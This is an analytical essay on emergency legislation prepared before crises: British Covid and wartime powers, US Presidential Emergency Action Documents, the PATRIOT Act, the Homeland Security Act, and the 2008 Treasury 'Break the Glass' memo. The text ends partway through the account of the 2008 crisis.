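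These safeguards were stricter than anything in the 1933 banking law, but they applied only to the Coronavirus Act. The rules that kept people in England at home came from the 1984 Act. Regulations under that Act last as long as ministers specify, and Parliament cannot amend them. By March 2022 the government had laid 582 Covid-related instruments before the UK Parliament. Of these, 118 used the "made affirmative" procedure, under which an urgent rule takes effect at once and members vote on it up to 28 days later. Some were not very urgent. On 11 May 2020 the government advised people to wear face coverings, but it did not make them compulsory on public transport until 15 June, which left enough time to hold a vote first.

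The Inquiry recommended that Parliament normally approve such regulations before they take effect. When that is impossible, the regulations should expire, typically within two months, and ministers should report on their use every two months. It also asked the government to review whether the 2004 Act could serve as a stopgap while Parliament considers a fuller bill.

In its March 2026 reply, the UK government (2026) agreed to the review, which is due by March 2027. On scrutiny, it agreed that sunset clauses and reports can be useful, but left the choice of procedure to whichever government faces the next emergency. Ministers have the strongest reasons to choose a quick procedure during an emergency, so the recommendation on scrutiny may make little difference.

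The same government plans another bill. In a pandemic strategy published on the same day as the reply, the UK government (2026) called the influenza draft "a useful starting point" but said its provisions had proved insufficient. The health department is to write an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" by March 2027, covering every route by which a disease can spread. The bill will have separate modules so that ministers can pick those that suit the disease. This should reduce the risk of preparing for the wrong illness, although in 2020 the drafters' bigger mistake was misjudging what the government would want to do. The department also plans to review the draft regularly and consult Parliament on it between pandemics, which would let members debate the powers before anyone needs them.

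## Emergency documents kept ready in advance

Britain's influenza bill was almost finished in January 2020, but it still had to go through Parliament. The United States government keeps draft executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress ready for emergencies, and many of them would need only the president's signature. Dwight Eisenhower's administration wrote the first of these Presidential Emergency Action Documents, or PEADs, in the 1950s to keep the government working after a Soviet nuclear attack, and later administrations extended them to other emergencies.

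According to the Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President’s Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022), none of the documents has ever leaked, and no president has declassified or used one. The center, a legal research and advocacy group, has therefore had to collect other government papers that mention them.

### What the records show

The best primary evidence comes from the sheets that a presidential library leaves in place of papers it withholds, which give each paper's type, length and date. The sheets in the George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Binder* (2022) describe a set of PEADs from January 1989, the month Ronald Reagan left office. Each numbered item has a summary, a draft and comments. Item A-101 is a two-page proclamation, and A-301 is an executive order. A-102 is a message to Congress with a draft joint resolution, which becomes law in the same way as a bill.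 At least three items include such resolutions, so the collection contains both orders that a president could sign alone and finished drafts that Congress would have to pass.

The comments on a draft are sometimes longer than the draft itself. B-202, a two-page draft executive order, has nine pages of comments. This suggests that someone examined it carefully, but both the draft and the comments are secret.

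Officials also revise the documents. One folder at the George W. Bush Presidential Library holds a version "Revised as of October 2008". Archivists withheld all of a 52-page presentation on an "Update Project" from another folder. The Bush administration began a general review in 2004 and returned to it in 2006 and 2008. The Brennan Center found that officials added eight documents, bringing the total to 56, and that there were still 56 in 2017.

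The subjects of the early documents are known only from official papers that describe them. Past versions authorised the detention of "dangerous persons", censorship of the news, and martial law. Others suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, or set up military areas like those of the Second World War. One stopped production of the Federal Register, the gazette where the government normally publishes presidential orders.

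The clearest case from more recent decades concerns section 706 of the Communications Act. Congress passed it during the Second World War to let a president close or take over telephone and telegraph facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. The Bush records show that officials reviewed at least one document for invoking it, and suggest that they added three more.

The Clinton Presidential Library's *Presidential Emergency Action Directives (PEAD)* lists about 7,793 pages that archivists processed in 2025, but most concern sanctions, the Y2K computer problem and emergency powers other than the directives. The library searched National Security Council emails for the acronym "PEAD" and found a few batches, from April 1994 and from 1999 and 2000.

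### What outsiders infer

A June 2008 memo reported that Justice Department lawyers were still revising one document "in light of recent Supreme Court opinion". The Brennan Center concludes that the opinion was *Boumediene v. Bush*, which that month upheld the right of Guantanamo Bay prisoners to challenge their detention, and that an old document suspending habeas corpus had therefore survived. The dates make the link to *Boumediene* convincing. It is less certain that a document suspending habeas corpus had survived, because an order could deal with detention without suspending habeas corpus, and the lawyers may have been narrowing the document.

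The fear of an internet "kill switch" depends on how a president could read section 706. One official wrote that the section was "very broad", and a president might claim that "wire communication" includes the internet, but the Brennan Center does not cite a draft order that reads it this way. William Arkin, a specialist on PEADs, noticed that the released papers hardly mention the military and suggested that officials discussed its role at a higher level of classification. He may be right, but nobody can check this from these records.

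At least one of the emergency documents relied on an act of Congress, and others were requests for Congress to pass legislation. *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy* (Abramsky, 2026) therefore goes too far in calling the documents extra-constitutional by definition. Some may well be unlawful, but outsiders cannot tell which.

### The War Book and the 1939 Act

Britain has released far more of its equivalent papers. Its War Book was a manual that set out what ministers and officials should do as war approached and began, and each department kept its own version. The plans also included a finished draft of an emergency powers bill, written because of what had happened in 1914.

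On 7 August 1914, three days after Britain declared war, the home secretary asked the Commons for emergency powers with no draft of the bill and "only half a sheet of notes". Sir Samuel Hoare, home secretary in 1939, described the scene in a parliamentary debate that year (Hansard, 1939). The War Office had wanted to put the army's emergency powers into a single Act before the war, but Graham, in *Public Order in Britain*, writes that the government was still resisting less than five weeks before the war began. Parliament passed the 1914 bill in a day without discussion, then had to amend the law later that month, in November, twice in early 1915 and again in 1916. People also sued the government over its wartime actions, often successfully.

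In 1924, officials began studying the powers needed for another war, according to *Organisation at the Centre*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's war economy. By July 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated war planning, had approved a draft bill and a full code of regulations. Officials drafted about forty more bills over the next two years. In April 1939 the Cabinet agreed to split the regulations into one set for use before war broke out and a harsher set for afterward. Officials numbered the first set consecutively so that gaps in the numbering would not reveal the second.

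The Cabinet decided on 22 August 1939 to introduce the Emergency Powers (Defence) Bill. Hoare opened the main Commons debate at 6.45 p.m. on 24 August, the Lords took the bill up at 9.30, and the Speaker reported royal assent soon after ten. Viscount Samuel, speaking for the Liberals, said that Parliament had agreed "to forgo any detailed examination at all" (Hansard). The Act allowed the government to make regulations for public safety, defence, public order and essential supplies, and these regulations could amend or suspend an Act of Parliament.

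Fifteen years of preparation saved almost no parliamentary time, since the improvised bill of 1914 had also passed in a day, but it improved the law's content. The 1939 Act spelled out powers that the first Act of 1914 had left implicit. It covered most of what the government needed until May 1940, when it asked for industrial conscription, which the Act had deliberately excluded. The official history concludes that lack of legal powers never hampered the war effort.

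Ministers could still be slow to use the power once they had it. In the August debate Arthur Greenwood, for Labour, complained that the chancellor was asking people not to send capital abroad when the government was about to get the power to stop them. The official history estimates that the delay in imposing exchange controls cost perhaps £200 million.

The planners also put off the hardest question, the home secretary's power to detain people on suspicion, by leaving it for ministers to review before the power came into use. In the rush of August 1939 the review never took place, and the regulation took effect on 1 September anyway. MPs attacked it the following month, along with the rules on censorship and propaganda. Such pressure made the government modify some regulations and use others more sparingly. The courts did less to restrain the government, since the judges of the House of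 Lords ruled in November 1941 that they could not ask whether the home secretary's grounds for detaining someone were reasonable.

### A signature or a vote

An executive can sign a prepared document faster than a legislature can pass a bill, but the difference matters mainly when legislators cannot meet. The British Parliament passed emergency legislation in one evening in 1939, and Congress did so in one day in March 1933. After a nuclear attack on Washington, however, Congress might be unable to pass even a well-drafted bill.

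That is the strongest reason for having PEADs. Mark Medish, a National Security Council official under Bill Clinton, described them to Abramsky as contingency plans for keeping the government going. A president would have to issue some orders in such a catastrophe, and lawyers with months to draft them should write better ones than exhausted staff working in the middle of it. Secrecy also has a purpose, because an enemy who had read the plans could try to defeat them. These arguments are much weaker for a pandemic or civil unrest, when Congress could still meet.

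A bill must become public when it is introduced, and in 1939 even a few hours of exposure had some effect. The opposition asked for a time limit, and the Act was to lapse after twelve months unless both Houses renewed it. Trade union leaders met Hoare the day before the debate, and he assured them that the government would stay out of labour disputes. He also promised not to bring in internment or press censorship before war began. According to Hansard, he refused a two-month limit, which an MP wanted so that a committee could examine the bill properly in the meantime.

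Legislators have also voted on the standing powers in ordinary statutes, such as the Trading with the Enemy Act, Britain's 1984 public health powers, or the American law behind the emergency currency of 1914. Nobody outside the executive has approved the text of a PEAD. Government lawyers review the drafts, as the 2008 memo shows, but they work for the president who would sign them. A court could later strike down an order, perhaps after the government had detained people under it.

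The main objection to PEADs is that no outside body tests their legality before they are used. *It's the Power, Stupid* (2026), a Washington Spectator essay by Medish and Joel McCleary, a former aide to Jimmy Carter, opens with a warning from Justice Robert Jackson. His 1944 dissent in *Korematsu v. United States*, on the wartime removal of Japanese Americans, described a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon". Jackson meant a legal precedent, but the comparison suits a draft order at least as well. Britain's detention power is more direct evidence for the objection, because its planners knew it needed further review but ran out of time.

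A draft bill can also be kept secret. After the Second World War, British officials prepared a new emergency powers bill, approved it in 1948 and kept it under review. A 1963 government note in The National Archives' *Emergency powers 1963* says that ministers at an emergency headquarters might have to govern "without the Crown or Parliament", and that the government need not disclose this until it had to. The bill could also validate regulations that ministers had already made without a vote. The note admits that the bill's "full effect" is "not immediately obvious", so MPs given one evening to read it might well have missed what it allowed.

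Both kinds of document go out of date. Officials revised the War Book almost continuously, and the Bush administration's review updated old PEADs after the September 11 attacks. Broad wording offers some protection against this, but it makes the government's intentions less clear. Britain's industrial plans were still elementary in September 1939, so the drafters wrote a regulation allowing the government to control almost any industry. The 2020 influenza draft had specific clauses that gave Parliament a better idea of what ministers intended, but it left out the powers for a lockdown. Section 706 has aged in another way, since the spread of electronic communication may have enlarged a power that Congress wrote for telephones and telegrams.

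### Proposals to show the documents to Congress

American law requires the executive to tell at least some members of Congress about covert military and intelligence operations, but not about PEADs. The Brennan Center has found no evidence that the relevant committees have ever seen them. During Donald Trump's first term, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed the REIGN Act, which would require presidents to hand over the documents, according to a press release carried by the Framingham Source.

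Sponsors have since put disclosure sections into several larger bills. Republican Senator Rand Paul's *REPUBLIC Act* (2024) includes one and would also limit other emergency powers. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025) has a section with the same heading, in a title also called the REPUBLIC Act. S. 2838, a U.S. Senate bill from September 2025, contains another version. Representative Steve Cohen's separate bill has made no progress since he introduced it in June 2025, according to congress.wiki's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025).

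The same website's summary of Cohen's bill gives the usual objection, that wider access could expose sensitive plans and increase the risk of leaks. This is a reason to tell only a few members of Congress with security clearance, as already happens with covert operations, rather than none at all.

In August 2026, Medish and McCleary warned that Trump might declare an emergency around the November midterm elections and activate the documents. *Are the secrets to a postelection coup locked in a White House safe?* (Bunch, 2026) repeated the warning in October. The warning was a prediction about Trump's conduct, and nothing new about the documents' contents has become public.

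Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, according to Raw Story's *Trump makes late-day move seen as ploy to kneecap Dems' looming probes* (2026). The pending bills lapse that month, but their sponsors can reintroduce them, and committee chairs who favour disclosure could then hold hearings on them. Enactment is much less likely while Trump can veto them.

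## After 11 September 2001: the USA PATRIOT Act and the Department of Homeland Security

Congress passed two large domestic security laws after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and both had earlier versions. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which mainly widened the government's surveillance powers, on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks. The Homeland Security Act, which brought 22 agencies into a new department, did not become law until 25 November 2002. Before the attacks, however, a national commission had recommended a smaller version of the department, and a congressman had turned the recommendation into a bill.

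Much of the PATRIOT Act's text predated the attacks, but a good part of it came from Congress's own bills or from court rulings, and Congress refused some of the powers that the Justice Department had wanted longest. Critics have often described the Act as a law that the government had waiting, which is about half true.

### The Attorney General's draft

On 13 September the Senate attached a first set of surveillance provisions to a spending bill by voice vote. Six days later the attorney general, John Ashcroft, brought a broad draft to a meeting at the Capitol and asked Congress to pass it by the end of the week. Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, brought his own proposals, and the two sides bargained for the next month. The Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001) is the best source on what they changed. It contains the Senate's final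 debate and Leahy's section-by-section comparison of the bill with Ashcroft's draft.

Little of this bargaining happened in public. Ashcroft appeared before Leahy's committee for an hour and three-quarters on 25 September, and he had not answered its written questions when the bill passed. On 30 September the administration agreed that judges should oversee the sharing of wiretap and grand jury information with intelligence agencies, but it backed out within two days. Party leaders introduced the resulting bill on 4 October and took it to the Senate floor without a committee markup. The Senate passed it on 11 October by 96 to 1.

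The House Judiciary Committee worked on its own bill. The committee's chairman and senior Democrat released a compromise, already called the PATRIOT Act, on 2 October, according to EPIC's *Counter-Terrorism Proposals*, a log kept by a privacy group. The committee approved its bill unanimously, but the House leadership set it aside, and on 12 October the House passed a version of the Senate's bill instead. This changed the law's content because the committee had deleted a power to search homes without promptly telling the owner, and the Senate had kept it.

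Leahy wanted a conference committee to settle the remaining differences, but House leaders instead put the informally negotiated text into a new bill. The House passed it on 24 October by 357 votes to 66, and the Senate passed it the next day by 98 to 1, with Russ Feingold of Wisconsin opposed. In *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (History News Network, 2005), a law professor complained that most House Democrats had received the bill only shortly before they voted.

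### Where five of the provisions came from

A roving wiretap lets investigators follow a suspect from one telephone to another on a single court order. Congress first allowed them in 1986, for criminal cases only, in a law Leahy had sponsored. Investigators had to show that the suspect was changing telephones to evade surveillance. In its *Fact Sheet on Administration Anti-Terrorism Proposals* (1996), the White House asked Congress to relax this test, which was hard to meet early in a case. Someone carrying several mobile phones, for example, might be doing so only to cheat the telephone company.

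In 1996 Congress was unwilling to expand wiretap powers. RCR Wireless' *Anti-Terrorism Legislation Including Wiretap Provision Passed* reports that a coalition of conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats removed roving wiretaps from an antiterrorism law that President Bill Clinton signed that April. In August the House passed another bill after removing its wiretap provisions in response to protests from civil liberties groups.

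The 1996 request concerned criminal cases, and Congress granted a version of it in 1998. Section 206 of the PATRIOT Act extended roving wiretaps to foreign intelligence cases, which come under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) and go before a special court that sits in secret. The drafters of 2001 modelled the new power on the rule already in force for criminal cases, so that rule was a closer precedent for section 206 than the 1996 request.

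Other items on the 1996 list match the PATRIOT Act more closely. The White House had wanted intelligence investigators to be able to get orders for pen registers, which record the numbers dialled from a telephone, by stating that the information was relevant to an investigation, and Section 214 largely allowed this. It had also wanted the power to demand records from hotels, transport companies and storage firms in intelligence cases. Section 215 covered the records of any business, although it required a court order. But the Act contained nothing like the 1996 proposals for chemical markers in explosives or controls on encryption.

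Section 216 extended pen registers to the internet and made a single order valid nationwide. The old law described a device "attached" to a telephone line, and an order was valid only in the issuing court's district. In 1996 a hacker had broken into Defense Department computers through a machine at Harvard. Investigators traced the calls as far as the long-distance company MCI, but they needed a second order to go further, and by then the hacker had disconnected.

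Leahy had been trying to update this law since 1998, when Ashcroft, then a senator, joined him in introducing the first of three bills. Under existing law, a judge had to sign the order once a government lawyer certified that the information was relevant. Leahy's bill of April 2000 would have let judges check whether the facts supported a request. It would also have covered computers and made orders valid nationwide. The Clinton administration accepted a stronger judicial check in 2000, and the House Judiciary Committee approved one. Bush's Justice Department rejected it, so section 216 included the two changes investigators wanted, computer coverage and nationwide orders, but not the stronger judicial check.

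Delayed-notice searches originated in the courts. Officers normally leave a copy of the warrant when they search a home. Appeals courts ruled in 1986 and 1990 that a judge could let officers delay telling the owner, usually for no more than seven days, if they looked around without taking anything. Ashcroft's draft would have allowed secret seizures as well, and delays of up to 90 days. Section 213 as enacted required officers to show a reasonable necessity before seizing anything and to give notice within a "reasonable" period.

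Feingold told the Senate that the government could avoid immediate notice in virtually every case, and pointed out that the section applied to all federal crimes. Orrin Hatch of Utah, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, replied that it only codified a practice in use throughout the country. Both had a point, since the practice was established but courts had kept it narrower than the Act did.

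The rules on money laundering came from Congress, and Ashcroft's draft contained almost none of them. In 2000 the House Banking Committee approved a bill that would have let the Treasury act against foreign banks and countries it considered a money-laundering risk. The bill died in the Senate, where the banking committee's chairman, Phil Gramm, opposed it. Senators John Kerry and Carl Levin introduced further bills in 2001, before the attacks. Title III of the PATRIOT Act gives the Treasury these powers, including the power to cut a foreign bank off from accounts at American banks. It also bars American banks from holding accounts for "shell" banks, which have no physical presence anywhere. House leaders left all of this out of the bill the House passed on 12 October, passed it separately five days later, and then agreed to include it in the final act.

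The fifth provision, section 218, changed the purpose test for foreign intelligence surveillance. Because FISA lets the government watch an agent of a foreign power without the evidence of crime that an ordinary wiretap requires, an official had to certify that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance. Appeals courts read this to mean the primary purpose, and officials came to keep intelligence and criminal investigators apart, an arrangement known as "the wall". The Hoover Institution's *Skating on Stilts* describes a decade of conflict within the government over the wall. It also describes agents who wanted to look for a suspected terrorist shortly before the attacks but were forbidden to act on what they had learned.

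Ashcroft's draft changed "the purpose" to "a purpose". At the hearing on 25 September, Senator Dianne Feinstein of California suggested "a significant purpose". The Justice Department produced a legal opinion defending Feinstein's wording instead of its own, and Congress enacted it. The complaint behind the change was years old, but the enacted wording was proposed two weeks after the attacks.

### What the negotiators added and removed

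Many members of Congress used the bill to pass earlier proposals of their own that had not yet become law. Leahy added substantial parts of a crime victims bill from earlier in 2001, and the rules on biological weapons drew on a bill that Joe Biden had introduced in the previous Congress. A fund for counterterrorism costs came from a bill that Leahy and Hatch had introduced in August.

Section 106, one of the administration's own requests, was older still. It let the president confiscate the property of foreigners involved in an attack on the United States. Presidents had held a similar power until 1977 under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Roosevelt had used to close the banks.

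Other provisions responded to the attacks or to events after them. One subtitle protected the immigration status of people whose spouses or parents had died on 11 September. A separate section made it a federal crime to attack mass transport. In early October, a passenger on a Greyhound bus in Tennessee had cut the driver's throat and caused a crash that killed six people. Leahy pointed out that federal law might not have covered the attack even if the passenger had been a terrorist.

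Leahy called the detention of immigrants a "major and controversial new power". Ashcroft had asked for authority to hold any foreigner indefinitely by certifying that the person endangered national security. Section 412 required the government to bring criminal charges or start deportation within seven days, and let the person challenge the detention in court. The government could still hold some people for much longer if it could not deport them.

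Congress removed several of the administration's most aggressive requests. One would have let prosecutors use wiretaps by foreign police that would have been illegal in the United States. Another would have let the government freeze a defendant's assets before conviction, even if the assets were unrelated to the alleged crime. According to Feingold, the Justice Department had wanted this power for years and was taking advantage of the emergency to get it. Negotiators also removed broad access to tax returns and a clause that would have protected tobacco companies from racketeering suits over foreign taxes.

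### Was it already written?

By a rough count from Leahy's comparison, five of the 24 sections in Title II, on surveillance, match Ashcroft's draft, eleven are narrower or otherwise altered, and eight were not in the draft. Leahy had helped to win the concessions listed and may have overstated some of them. Even so, the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that Congress passed a finished draft with small changes.

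However, the count compares the Act with a document from 19 September, and the claim is about texts from before the attacks. Ashcroft's department produced its draft in eight days, so it must have relied heavily on existing material. Feingold said that some provisions seemed to have been "drafted in haste" and that others came from an FBI "wish list" that Congress had rejected. His account fits the evidence better than the stronger one in History News Network, whose writer recalled observers calling the bill a collection of extreme proposals that had been repeatedly rejected. The money-laundering rules and Leahy's internet tracing bills were not extreme, and the courts had already accepted a form of delayed-notice search.

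The Justice Department had earlier opposed one of the powers it demanded in 2001. In 2000 Feinstein and Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, proposed letting investigators pass foreign intelligence from criminal wiretaps to the intelligence agencies. The department, then under Clinton, replied that existing law allowed this in important cases and that the change could damage prosecutions. The Senate passed a weaker version, but the House did not act on it. A year later Ashcroft wanted a broader power and refused to let judges supervise it.

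When the drafters did reuse old text, they often took it from the criminal code. The Justice Department defended the law on a web page, *The USA PATRIOT Act*, by arguing that it gave terrorism investigators tools long used against drug dealers and organised crime. The department quoted Biden's remark that "what's good for the mob should be good for terrorists". The argument is weaker for sections that reached people who were not suspects, such as section 215. But the reuse of existing rules helps explain how the department could write so quickly, because extending a rule takes less drafting than inventing one.

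The attacks changed votes more than they produced new ideas. In May 1995, a month after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut proposed letting officials start an emergency wiretap in a terrorism case 48 hours before they had a court order. In the debate (Congressional Record, 1995), Hatch objected that Lieberman's definition of domestic terrorism might cover a sit-in by an environmental or gay rights group, and said he did not think Congress should "expand the wiretap laws any further". The Senate rejected the amendment on a largely party-line vote, with Ashcroft in the majority.

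The PATRIOT Act's definition of domestic terrorism was very similar to Lieberman's. Both follow an older legal definition of international terrorism, so the similarity does not prove that the Act's drafters copied his. In 2001 Hatch argued for the bill by citing the thousands of people who had just died.

Without the earlier texts, Congress would very likely still have passed a surveillance law that autumn, as the vote of 13 September suggests, but it would probably have been shorter. The money-laundering title is the clearest case of preparation changing the content, because the administration had not asked for it and nobody could have written such detailed rules and settled them with two banking committees in six weeks.

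### The powers that expired

Ashcroft's draft had no sunset clause, and neither did the Senate's first bill. The House insisted on one, with support from its Republican majority leader, Dick Armey. The administration tried and failed to remove it in the final negotiations, and the two sides agreed on an expiry date of 31 December 2005. The clause covered most of the new foreign intelligence powers, but not delayed-notice searches or the internet tracing orders in section 216.

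Congress missed the renewal deadline. In December 2005 Leahy (2005) supported a six-month extension to allow more time for changes, but the House cut it to five weeks. The full renewal became law on 9 March 2006 and made all but two of the expiring provisions permanent. It also tightened some powers, including the already permanent power to conduct delayed-notice searches, which now normally required notice within 30 days. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* describes a bitter debate in which the administration insisted on keeping every power but disclosed almost nothing about how it had used them.

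Only sections 206, on roving wiretaps, and 215, on business records, still had an end date. Congress extended them several times, along with a 2004 provision for surveillance of foreign terrorists who belong to no known group. In January 2011 the Department of Justice (2011) warned congressional leaders that all three "vital provisions" would expire the following month, and Congress renewed them again.

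Few members knew how section 215 was being used when they renewed it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using the section to collect the records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls. Feingold had warned in 2001 that it would allow a "fishing expedition", though his examples were library and medical records. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 did not authorise the programme, and Brookings (2016) concluded that the Bush and Obama administrations had ignored limits in the statute.

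The three provisions lapsed for a day that June, before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which revived them and ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal. The expiry date gave opponents of bulk collection leverage in 2015 but not in 2011, when they did not know the programme existed.

### The agency proposed before the attacks

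The law that created the Department of Homeland Security began with a better-known document, *Road Map for National Security*. This was the last report of the US Commission on National Security/21st Century, which the Defense Department set up in 1998 under two former senators, the Democrat Gary Hart and the Republican Warren Rudman. The commission's first report, in 1999, predicted that Americans would probably die in attacks on American soil, possibly in large numbers. *Road Map for National Security* came out at the end of January 2001 and recommended a National Homeland Security Agency.

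The commission wanted to build the agency around the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handled disaster relief. The Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol would join the agency but remain distinct organisations. The three belonged to the departments of transportation, the treasury and justice, none of which treated border security as its main business. The agency would also take over some small offices that protected computer networks and other infrastructure.

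On 21 March 2001, almost six months before the attacks, Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, introduced a House bill that closely followed this plan. It got a hearing but no vote. In May Bush asked the vice-president, Dick Cheney, to review the government's readiness for an attack with weapons of mass destruction, and the bill made no further progress before September.

Even after the attacks, Bush did not want a new department. On 8 October he created an Office of Homeland Security in the White House by executive order and put Tom Ridge, the former governor of Pennsylvania, in charge. Ridge was supposed to coordinate dozens of agencies but could not give them orders or control their budgets. When his staff proposed merging the border agencies that winter, the departments that would have lost those agencies objected. The White House also annoyed members of Congress by refusing to let Ridge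 testify formally, on the ground that he was a presidential adviser.

On 11 October 2001, Lieberman, who by then chaired the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, introduced a bill with the Republican Arlen Specter to create a homeland security department. The committee approved an expanded version in May 2002, though most of its Republicans opposed it. The White House was still arguing that a new cabinet department would not solve the problem.

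### The President's reversal

On 6 June 2002 Bush announced on television that he wanted a department after all, and a larger one than Lieberman's. A handful of White House aides had planned it in secret since April. They told most cabinet secretaries only at the last moment, presumably because the secretaries would have defended their agencies as they had that winter. The timing helped Bush politically. Lieberman's bill was gaining support, and on the day of the speech the agent Coleen Rowley was telling the Senate how FBI headquarters had obstructed an investigation before the attacks.

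The House passed the administration's bill in late July, but it stalled in the Senate over the rights of the department's employees. Bush wanted freedom to change the rules on pay and discipline and to exclude workers from unions on security grounds, and most Democrats refused. Republicans campaigned on the dispute that autumn, most famously against Max Cleland, a Georgia senator who had lost three limbs in Vietnam. Cleland lost his seat, and Republicans won control of the Senate. The outgoing Senate then passed the bill on 19 November by 90 votes to 9, with most of the flexibility Bush had asked for.

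The department that opened in early 2003 had about 170,000 employees. It included all four of the main agencies in the commission's plan, along with the Secret Service, the immigration service, the new airport screening agency and a laboratory that studied animal diseases. The FBI and the CIA stayed out, although their failure to share information was a major reason for the demand for reform. The idea and core of the department came from the earlier plans, while the White House aides chose much of the rest in a few weeks.

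### How auditors judged the merger

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes in January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved. It warned that large reorganisations usually take five to seven years to work. The merger took longer, and the department did not get a clean audit opinion on all its financial statements until the 2013 fiscal year. The office, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2011 that the department had made real progress in its main missions but that weak management was still holding it back. In 2013 it narrowed the high-risk listing to the department's management.

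The worst failure came in August 2005, when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and FEMA responded slowly and in confusion. Congressional inquiries blamed local and state officials as well as the department, and found that FEMA had lost staff and influence since the merger. Congress restored some of FEMA's independence the following year. No one can know how the commission's smaller agency would have performed. It might have avoided some of these problems because FEMA would have been at its centre, but it would also have given a disaster agency several new security duties.

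### Six weeks and fourteen months

Readiness cannot explain why the USA PATRIOT Act passed so much faster than the Homeland Security Act. Thornberry's homeland security bill was more complete on 11 September than anything the Justice Department is known to have had, and Congress passed both laws in response to the same attack.

The PATRIOT Act gave agencies powers they wanted and took almost nothing from other parts of the government. Its natural opponents were civil liberties groups, whose allies in Congress risked being blamed for the next attack. The administration sponsored the act from the start and used their fear of blame to press for a quick vote.

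A new department, by contrast, meant that cabinet secretaries would lose agencies, employees might lose union rights, and committee chairs could lose authority over agencies they had long overseen. Bush also had the easier option of setting up an office by executive order. His opposition to the department accounts for nearly nine of the fourteen months, and the dispute over employees accounts for most of the rest. Congress was more willing to reorganize the executive branch than its own committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reported that the department still answered to at least 88 congressional committees and subcommittees.

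## The 2008 bank rescue and the "Break the Glass" memo

The plan that preceded the American bank rescue of 2008 was confidential, unlike the homeland security commission's report. In April 2008 two Treasury officials, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, finished a ten-page memo called "Break the Glass", after the fire alarms meant only for emergencies. On 3 October Congress gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks. Eleven days later the Treasury announced that it would spend the first $250 billion on shares in the banks instead.

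Between the memo and the law, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill on 20 September, asking for much less than it had considered in the memo. Popular accounts tend to conflate the memo with the law. For example, *Break the Glass* (McCormick, 2023) says the memo "formed the bones" of the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the fund that the law created.

### The April memo

Henry Paulson became Treasury secretary in July 2006 and told President George W. Bush that month that a financial crisis was overdue. When Bush asked what would cause it, Paulson talked about derivatives and hedge funds but not mortgages, as he recalls in the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*. Treasury staff then worked through possible emergencies, such as terrorist attacks, power cuts and the failure of a large firm, but prepared only broad outlines of a response.

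The planning became more specific after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 and the Federal Reserve financed its sale to a competitor. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, writes that the memo went through more than a dozen versions as officials discussed it with the Federal Reserve. Paulson took it to the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, on 15 April.

The memo addressed a crisis in which banks had too little capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Many banks owned securities backed by mortgages that borrowers were failing to repay. The memo described four options. The Treasury could buy these "toxic" assets and hire private managers for them, with taxpayers taking the eventual gains or losses. It could insure the assets instead. It could refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, which would make the securities backed by them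 safer. Or it could buy shares in the banks, which would add capital directly.

Swagel and Kashkari envisioned a $500 billion fund. They had in mind an estimated $250 billion in losses on mortgage securities at American financial institutions, and thought a mix of asset purchases, share purchases and new private investment could roughly offset them.

The memo also raised two objections to buying assets, quoted in a note by Andrew Ross Sorkin, the journalist who obtained it, and reproduced in a blog post, *CNBC* (2013). Without a companion programme, "for which there would be enormous political pressure", the purchases would do nothing for homeowners, and banks might not resume lending. Critics later made both complaints about TARP.

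According to McCormick, Kashkari later described the memo as "No details, just concepts". It was therefore much less complete than Awalt's finished draft.

### Waiting until the crisis was at the doorstep

Every option in the memo needed new legislation, and Swagel saw no prospect of getting it that spring. The economy was still growing, and the government had only begun sending out the tax rebates that Congress had approved in February to support it. Democrats controlled both chambers and distrusted the Bush White House. Swagel could not imagine Congress voting for a $500 billion fund in those conditions, still less the Treasury obtaining one without using it immediately. Paulson and Bernanke would have to tell Congress that the financial system was on the verge of collapse, and by then it might be too late.

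Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), three of Paulson's other aides, give a further reason in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*. They recall a fear that if the Treasury asked for emergency powers and Congress refused, the refusal might set off the collapse the powers were meant to prevent.

These are former officials defending their own decision, but the case of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed mortgage companies, supports them. Paulson began seeking stronger regulation of both companies in 2006. The House passed a bill in 2007, but nothing became law until the companies were close to failure. Paulson asked for emergency powers over them on 13 July 2008, and the powers became law on 30 July.

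The Treasury drafted its legislation only after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September. Politics do not explain why it had no bill ready earlier, since Awalt had faced equally poor prospects and had written one anyway. Swagel notes that staff always expected the details of a response to depend on the crisis, which is a fair reason not to write detailed rules in April. Secrecy may have been another reason, since news of a draft bank rescue could have frightened investors. But lawyers could have spent the summer on questions that would arise in any version of the bill, such as who would oversee the spending.

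### Three pages become an Act

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG the next day. A large money market fund then announced losses on Lehman's debt. Investors had considered such funds as safe as bank accounts, and they withdrew about $200 billion from them over two weeks. Large companies that relied on the funds for short-term loans told the Treasury that they might soon run out of cash.

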